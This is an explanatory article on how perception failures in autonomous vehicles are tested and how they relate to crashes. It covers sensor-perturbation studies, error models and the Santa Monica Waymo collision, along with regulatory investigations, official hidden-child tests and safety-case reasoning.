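Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared the effects of the same sensor-data edits on recorded data and on a real, moving car. Their Volkswagen Passat drove at 20 km/h along a public street where parked cars stood partly in its lane, while software altered its sensor data live. The LiDAR system grouped nearby points into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and planned a path around the boxes.

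The metric for the recording is the share of boxes the system found in the clean data that it still found after the edit. The table gives this share averaged over three severity levels.

| LiDAR edit | Boxes kept in the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow field of view | 38% | Finished at one level, collided at two |
| Random point loss, stronger version | 74% | Finished at the strongest level |
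| Lost beams | 75% | Finished at one level, collided at two |
| Approximate fog | 77% | Collided at all three levels |
| Impulse noise | 96% | Collided at two levels, steered too little at one |
| Random point loss, milder version | 97% | Finished at one level, collided at two |

The stronger random loss removed about a quarter of the boxes and caused no failures, while impulse noise removed only 4% and caused a failure in every run. Across all the LiDAR edits, the rank correlation between lost boxes and failed runs was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.61. Only two of the five most harmful settings in the recording were also among the five most harmful on the road.

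Some of the mismatch may be chance, since the 119 on-road runs amount to about one per setting. The milder point loss looked more dangerous than the stronger one, which would be odd if the difference were real. But a single unlucky run can't explain why the runs with impulse noise failed at all three levels.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that flickering detections are the cause. In the LiDAR runs that finished, the system kept at least 94% of its detections of vehicles within 5 m, but vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared between frames. The LiDAR recording has five scans per second, so a car at 20 km/h travels 1.1 m for each missed scan, a large part of the gap beside a parked car. Repeated flickering can also keep the planner from settling on a path. Another possible cause is false detections, because noise can create clusters where there is no object. The share of detections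 kept doesn't count these.

The on-road weather tests were cruder than the best offline ones. Two detailed snow simulations averaged 22 and 36 s per scan, far too slow for a moving car, so the researchers instead used a rule that deletes a point at distance $x$ with probability $1-e^{-\alpha x}$ and adds false points near the car. The street had no pedestrian crossings or junctions, and the collisions were with stationary objects, so the study didn't test a child stepping into the road.

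The camera system steered directly from images, without a detector. The researchers retrained it on artificially damaged images, then drove both versions on a street with real mud or raindrops on the windscreen, in sun glare and on wet ground. The retrained version finished all 12 runs and the original finished one. The researchers had collected the training data on the same street, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

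However, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that mAP, and especially NDS, correlated strongly with results in simulated driving. Both correlated more strongly than a measure based on the planner's output, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions. Liao and colleagues also found that vehicles using detectors with higher scores collided less.

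These results are compatible with the street tests if the two kinds of study test different things. A car whose detector is better at everything will usually drive better, so scores can help a manufacturer choose between detectors. They are much less useful for predicting which fault will make a particular car crash. The 2023 study also used a single planner, and according to its conclusion, other planners may rely on different information.

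### Imitating a detector's mistakes

Running a full detector on simulated images takes a lot of computing power. A perception error model avoids this by starting from the true list of agents and altering it as a detector might. It deletes some agents, moves others and adds false ones, then passes the list to the planner. Testers can run far more scenarios this way, but the results are less reliable the more the simulated errors differ from those of a real detector.

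The simplest models treat every agent and every frame independently, which understates the danger of occlusion. Suppose a model deletes each pedestrian from each frame with 20% probability. Two pedestrians behind the same van would both disappear in only 4% of frames, although a real van might hide both whenever it hides one. The chance of missing one pedestrian for ten frames in a row would be about one in ten million, but a parked van can easily block the view for a second.

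In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the output of three camera detectors for nuScenes. The network learned each detector's typical errors from a map and the positions of all the agents in the scene. A set of random numbers determines which errors appear. A search can adjust these numbers within limits to look for errors that are still plausible but make the planner choose a path that leads to a collision.

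With typical errors in the style of the detector BEVFormer, 3.36% of the planned paths led to a collision, close to the 3.20% with the real detector's output. The search raised this to 4.47% when each random number could move one standard deviation from its average, and to 6.20% when it could move three, an 85% increase over the rate with typical errors.

This shows that the planner is fragile, but real driving wouldn't necessarily produce 85% more collisions. The search picks the worst errors it can find, and a combination of many unusual values may be very rare even if each value is plausible. The test also checks a single three-second plan against recorded traffic. A real car makes a new plan many times a second, and Kaul and colleagues note that this replanning can compensate for perception errors.

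*A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated car react. Its model is a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to link causes to effects. Fog, rain and darkness reduce the contrast of the camera image, which makes a missed vehicle more likely. Contrast below three times the noise is too low for reliable detection, and contrast above six times the noise is normally enough.

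In their simulations, a stationary car in the dark repeatedly dropped out of view, but the approaching car braked almost as it would have with perfect sensing. Mistaking two vehicles for one had more effect. When one vehicle pulled out from behind another, the model sometimes merged them into a single wide object that seemed closer than it was, and the car braked unnecessarily.

To simulate occlusion, either model would have to reproduce misses that last as long as an obstacle blocks the view and affect every agent behind it. *EMPERROR* can in principle learn that one agent hides another, but it can't account for hedges and walls missing from its map. Hanselmann and colleagues checked precision and box errors but not how often neighbouring agents disappear together. *EMPERROR* also produces each frame separately, so it has no direct way to control how long a miss lasts.

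Fei and colleagues leave ordinary occlusion to the simulator, which uses geometry to remove hidden agents before the error model runs. This handles lasting, shared misses behind simulated vehicles reasonably well. But the error model doesn't yet include lens occlusion, and its probabilities come from physical rules and engineering assumptions and have not been calibrated on real sensor data. It also appears to draw new errors at each time step, which may be why its dropouts were short enough to be harmless. Neither study has shown that its model matches how a real detector misses agents hidden behind a van.

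### A safe outcome without a better detection

A car can avoid a collision even if its detector recovers nothing. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested this with a simulated car that used cameras to follow another car and stay in its lane. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, but with the real detector it collided or left its lane in 45 of them.

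Their correction changes only how the controller uses the detector's output. A second network estimates which true situations could have produced the current reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the detector reports a 20 m gap, but the true gap in such fog could be anywhere from 12 to 24 m, the car drives as if it were 12 m. The method made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and those runs took only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

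The recovery rate for safe outcomes was therefore 73%, although the detector found no additional objects. The system is provably safe if the estimates always include the true situation and certain other conditions are met. On new data, the estimates included the true situation 91.2% of the time, and Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to estimates that missed it.

The result also depended heavily on the controller. The correction made 6 of 15 unsafe runs safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and all 15 with the third. All three controlled speed the same way and differed only in steering, which suggests that many of the failures were lane departures rather than collisions with the car ahead. Every scenario also included a car to follow, so the tests provide little evidence about cases such as a child whom the detector has never reported.

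*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARQ, a network that checks whether the current plan is still safe after a monitor reports a missed agent, and suggests another plan if it isn't. The vehicle needs to respond to a missed pedestrian on its planned path, but not to a missed parked car far from it. SPARQ identified 92% of the dangerous plans, and 72% of its danger warnings were correct. A method that assumed worst-case movement by the missed agent identified 99% of the dangerous plans, but only 30% of its warnings were correct.

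In these tests, the researchers gave SPARQ the missed agent's position. On the road, another system would first have to detect that an agent had been missed, which is most of the difficulty when a truck blocks every sensor.

A detector can also recover an object too late to prevent a collision. If the child reappears on the list when the car is 10 m away and travelling at 50 km/h, the car still needs 17.9 m to stop. Researchers testing a remedy should therefore report recovered detections, avoided collisions and unnecessary braking separately.

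### The influence of planner and scenario

All these collision counts may reflect the planner and the choice of scenarios more than the detector. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for this in *OnCue*. They inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into Waymo recordings and controlled the time between when each one became visible and when it would reach the car's path. The planners received the correct position of every visible agent, so the detector was in effect perfect.

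When the planner PDM-Closed had more time to react to cyclists, its collision rate fell from 59.1% to 5.5%. In the same kind of test, the collision rate of another planner, LatentDriver, rose with more reaction time. Researchers who tested only LatentDriver might conclude that detecting cyclists earlier is dangerous.

The scenarios matter just as much. Replaying 33,648 recordings without changes produced only three suitable conflicts with a hidden vehicle, whereas Ma and colleagues generated 13,572. These generated conflicts are useful for comparing planners but not for predicting a fleet's collision rate.

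The driving system's design can also weaken the link between a missed detection and a collision. Some planners receive the perception network's internal features as well as its list of agents. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that these features can contain information about objects missing from the list, so an agent counted as missed may still affect the car's path.

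Testers can reduce these problems by using several planners and running each scenario with perfect perception as well. If the car still crashes with perfect perception, a better detector wouldn't have helped. Ma and colleagues also check 1,316 possible manoeuvres for each encounter. In some encounters, at least one manoeuvre started after the hidden agent appears avoids the collision. In others, the search finds a safe manoeuvre only if the car starts it before the agent is visible.

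Detector scores don't measure whether a car will slow down for a child it can't yet see. Training can improve a planner's response once the child appears, but it may also make the car drive more slowly when no one is there. After Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on safe manoeuvres, its collision rate fell by 54.8 percentage points in encounters where it could still avoid a collision after the hidden agent appeared. With that agent removed, it covered 12.7 m less in eight seconds than it had before the training.

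## Crashes, official tests and the safety argument

In January 2026, investigators in two US federal investigations began examining how fast a car should pass a blocked view. The crash that prompted the investigations is unusual as evidence about detectors because, by the operator's account, the detector worked as intended.

### A detected child in Santa Monica

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the most detailed account. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign beside an elementary school in Santa Monica. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed the road quickly, passing between her family's car and the large SUV in front of it. The SUV was between her and an empty Waymo coming the other way. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front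 right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), by the road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives a slightly different account, describing the SUV as double-parked. It adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

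These figures also show how much the approach speed mattered. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. The highest speed from which the car would have stopped within the same braking distance is therefore

$$v = \sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

The car could have stopped in time if it had approached about 1 mph slower, and this estimate doesn't depend on how hard it braked. If it braked at the 7 m/s² used earlier, Waymo's comparison implies a human driver who starts braking about 0.3 s later. That driver could have stopped in time from about 12 mph, so the car's faster reaction would have let it stop in time from about 4 mph faster. The published speeds are approximate and the girl was moving, so this is only a rough reconstruction.

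The car was well below the 25 mph speed limit at the spot, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. By this estimate, a car still driving at 15 mph would probably have stopped before reaching her.

A recall score doesn't test that choice of speed. If Waymo's account is right, recall over visible agents would count the girl as found. Before she emerged, she was fully hidden from the car's sensors.

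### What the two sides dispute

Waymo presents the lower impact speed as evidence of a safety benefit. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replies that the company's comparison is too narrow. Waymo's model measures how well a driver reacts once the conflict is visible, but leaves out any caution the driver should have shown earlier. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that children often appear between stopped vehicles at school drop-off, so a careful driver would already have slowed down.

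In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that such a driver might have taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, asks Waymo to release its video, including footage of what the girl did before she emerged.

*Better Than Whom?* (2026), an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes by a supporter of automated driving, is sympathetic to Koopman's standard but raises several problems with it. If "reasonable" caution is defined only after a crash, every crash will prove that the car should have been more careful. Explanations given to regulators may become grounds for liability, which could push robotaxis off complicated streets. A stricter standard may also delay deployment, leaving more of the driving to people who are tired, drunk or distracted.

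The complaint about hindsight is weak in this case, as the article concedes. A regulator can specify cues such as school hours, a crossing guard and children on the pavement in advance. The article proposes fixed requirements for such obvious places. In other places, it proposes that companies disclose what the car perceived and did, and that regulators commit to the principle that a bad outcome alone doesn't imply fault.

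Local opinion was also divided, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. The Teamsters union called on California to suspend Waymo's permit. A street-safety group defended the cars, citing their steady speeds and quick reactions, and said speeding and distracted human drivers were the greater danger to children.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including in its speed. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the regulator's questions about school zones, degraded sensors and the detection of children, but not Waymo's answers. NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March did not determine a probable cause. On 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters article, mentioned the NHTSA investigation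 but reported no outcome. The article was mainly about a separate inquiry into whether a recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing lights.

### Tesla: does the car notice that it can't see?

The investigation of Tesla concerns degraded sensors in "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires a human to watch the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras. The driver can take over in time only if that software works.

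NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes, and by March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the detector and the software that should have noticed its weakness failed at the same time.

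Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes for part of the period the agency studied.

On 18 March 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which conditions the system can't recognise and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. According to the letter, a 2024 update had changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five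 years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as continuing. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not announced a finding that the cars are defective.

Software that monitors the cameras has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a detector. Drivers may learn to ignore it if it gives too many false warnings, so NHTSA has asked for data on its false alarms as well as its misses.

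Most of the masking tests described earlier don't record whether, or when, the system reports a problem as the simulated fog or dirt gets worse. Testers could add this measurement. Missing a car without warning is more dangerous than missing one after an early warning, but recall and mAP count both misses the same.

### Official tests with a hidden child

Two official programmes test how a whole car responds when a child appears from behind parked vehicles. Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars, and the US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, sets a legal minimum. The table gives the Euro NCAP scheme used from 2023 to 2025, before a revision for 2026, and the US rule as issued in 2024.

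| | Euro NCAP | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden road user | Child dummy moving at 5 km/h from the kerb side | Child dummy moving at 5 km/h from the right |
| Obstacle | Two parked cars | Two parked cars |
| Point of impact without braking | Middle of the car's front | Middle of the car's front |
| Test speeds | 10–60 km/h | 10–50 km/h |
| Light | Daylight | Daylight |
| Criterion | Up to 40 km/h, points depend on how much speed the car sheds, with full points for avoiding contact. Above that, it must shed at least 20 km/h | No contact |
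| Consequence | Points towards a rating | Required of new light vehicles from September 2029 |

The time the car has to stop depends on how far the parked cars are from its path, which is about 1 m in the Euro NCAP test. If the test car is 1.8 m wide, the dummy has to cover 1.9 m from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the test car's front, which takes 1.4 s. At 50 km/h, the car travels 19 m in that time. It needs 17.9 m to stop with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, so it has about 1 m to spare. At ten frames per second, one missed frame would use that up. Stronger braking, at 9 m/s², would leave room for about three missed frames.

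At 60 km/h, the Euro NCAP criterion is much easier to meet. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² could miss about four frames, hit the dummy at 40 km/h and still get credit. That is reasonable for a rating that rewards any reduction in harm, but it doesn't mean the car can protect a child at 60 km/h.

The US rule also tests for false alarms. In one test, the car drives between two parked cars with nobody there, and the system must not brake hard. This prevents a car from passing the tests by braking at every gap between parked vehicles. The system must also warn the driver if it detects that a blocked sensor prevents it from meeting the standard.

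Both tests exclude most of the conditions covered so far. They use clear weather, clean sensors and one dummy on a known path, and the hidden child appears only in daylight. Under the statistical bound given earlier, a few runs also can't establish a low failure rate.

These tests don't measure whether the car slows down before the child appears, which is their most important omission for Santa Monica. The tester sets the approach speed because the test is about the emergency response, so a car could pass every run and still drive too fast past a school.

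### Triggering conditions and perception disturbances

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, a subject called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Thick fog or a parked truck that blocks the view falls under this standard, because the sensors can work as designed and still provide too little information. A dead camera falls mainly under ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults.

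The central term is "triggering condition". Patel and Jung (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that it means a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. For the child in the street, the condition is the truck blocking the view, the system reaction is an empty list of agents, and the hazardous behaviour is the car keeping its speed.

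The manufacturer has to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions and show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. It can use those criteria to derive targets for individual parts, such as a limit on how often the detector may report an object that isn't there. Occlusion counts as a triggering condition only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, so a hedge that hides a parked car far from the road would not qualify.

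Japan's carmakers organise the problem by scenario. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) starts from a principle that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in 2019. Automated vehicles must not cause injuries or deaths in accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The framework combines the two properties:

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
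|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The vehicle must avoid the accident | The vehicle must reduce the harm |
| **Not foreseeable** | Developers collect such events to improve the system | Society deals with the harm, for example through insurance |

Uniform evaluation covers only the top left cell. The framework uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to calculate which conflicts such a driver could avoid, and counts those as preventable.

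The framework classes blind spots and weak signals as "perception disturbances". For each kind of sensor, it describes the physical cause of a disturbance and derives test scenarios from it. The LiDAR scenarios include weakened signals, noise and reflections from raindrops, and the camera scenarios include occlusion, lost contrast and overexposure. These scenarios are closer to the physics than tests that delete random points. The March 2026 version also adds pedestrian scenarios and extends the obstructed-view scenarios to ordinary roads, where children are more likely to emerge from behind parked vehicles.

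However, the framework excludes anticipation from uniform evaluation. It calls a situation "pre-critical" if risk factors exist but no hazard has yet developed, such as when a truck ahead carries cargo that looks likely to fall. The association regards the response at this stage as part of competition between manufacturers. A car's speed as it passes a school queue, before any child appears, would seem to belong to the same stage, which is largely what the dispute over Santa Monica is about.

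The UN's binding requirements are narrower than its principle. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car on motorway-type roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It still requires the car to avoid a pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, but only if the pedestrian is unobstructed. The manufacturer must also have a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. For example, the car could slow down, refuse to engage the system or hand control back to the driver. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies on a documented safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service instead of a minimum detection score.

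### Turning a test result into evidence

Patel and Jung show what is required for a detector's result to count in such a safety case. They trained four copies of the LiDAR detector PointPillars from different random starting points and measured uncertainty by the copies' disagreement or low confidence. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The aim is to keep the share of wrong detections among those it accepts, averaged over frames, within a set limit.

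The researchers chose a threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged under another, such as rain. A statistical test then gives one of three answers:

- The target holds in the new condition, so the result can serve as evidence there.
- The target fails, so the manufacturer must choose another threshold, add a safeguard elsewhere in the system or keep the car out of that condition.
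- The data can't decide, so the manufacturer must treat the condition as unverified and record more.

In one example, a threshold chosen to limit wrong detections to 10% gave about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections did not decline, so it would not have revealed the problem. The rain and clear recordings came from different places, so rain may not be the only cause.

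Transferred thresholds that met a stricter limit of 1% did so mainly by rejecting real cars, and they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Because a system that reports nothing makes no wrong detections, Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects, which is the target that matters for the child behind the truck.

All these results treat each frame as independent, which overstates the evidence. If each recorded sequence counts as one observation instead, neither KITTI nor nuScenes could show that any of the target limits held. Showing that a 1% limit holds requires at least 299 independent sequences to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, even if none contains a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, of which only 24 are daylight scenes with rain.

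Patel and Jung's procedure would also work with a shadow mask, although they didn't test occlusion. A manufacturer could set a limit on the share of partly hidden pedestrians that the detector fails to find in time, fix the confidence threshold on clean data, and then apply the mask to several hundred independent scenes. This would give a bound on the miss rate for that mask, which would be reported with the false-alarm rate. If the result were inconclusive, the manufacturer would have to treat streets with parked trucks as unverified.

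### The further premises

Even a precise miss rate is only one factor in the risk. A simple model of dangerous failures per million kilometres is

$$F = N\,q\,m\,u$$

where $N$ is the number of pedestrians who step into the car's path per million kilometres, $q$ the share of them who emerge from a blocked view, $m$ the chance that the detector finds such a pedestrian too late, and $u$ the chance that nothing else prevents the collision.

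With invented values of 1,000 pedestrians, 5%, 2% and 50%, the result is 0.5 failures per million kilometres. A perturbation test estimates only $m$, which is 2% here. If the mask is too mild and the true $m$ is 6%, the failure rate triples. If the cars drive near schools and $q$ is 20% instead of 5%, the failure rate quadruples, although the detector's score hasn't changed.

A safety argument therefore needs evidence for at least four other premises.

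1. **How often the condition occurs.** This has to come from driving records for the streets and hours in which the fleet will operate. The mix of conditions in a public dataset reflects where its makers chose to drive, and benchmark severity levels don't reflect frequency either.

2. **Whether the mask is realistic.** This requires the comparison with real obstacles proposed earlier. If the mask turns out milder than the real obstacle, the bound on $m$ doesn't apply to the road.

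3. **Whether the vehicle notices the loss.** For a parked truck, the car can work out which space its sensors can't reach. Fog, glare and dirt are harder, because a weakened sensor may return a plausible picture of an empty road. The manufacturer needs a measured rate of unnoticed degradation and a measured delay before the warning, which are the figures NHTSA has asked Tesla for.

4. **What the vehicle does then.** A driver-assistance system has to alert a human who may not be paying attention, so the argument must include how quickly people respond. A driverless car has to slow down, pull over or choose another route by itself.

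In the case of a blocked view, it is possible to calculate how much the car should slow down. If a child could appear at a distance $s$, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t_r^2 + \frac{2s}{a}} - t_r\right)$$

where $a$ is the deceleration and $t_r$ the reaction time. With a hard stop of 7 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s, the limit is about 36 km/h if the nearest hidden spot is 10 m ahead, and 24 km/h, or 15 mph, if it is 5 m ahead. A car that applied this rule to every parked vehicle would crawl along most city streets, so the manufacturer also has to justify where it applies the rule and where it accepts some risk. A tester can check that choice without a dummy, by parking a truck at the kerb, sending the car past and recording its speed.
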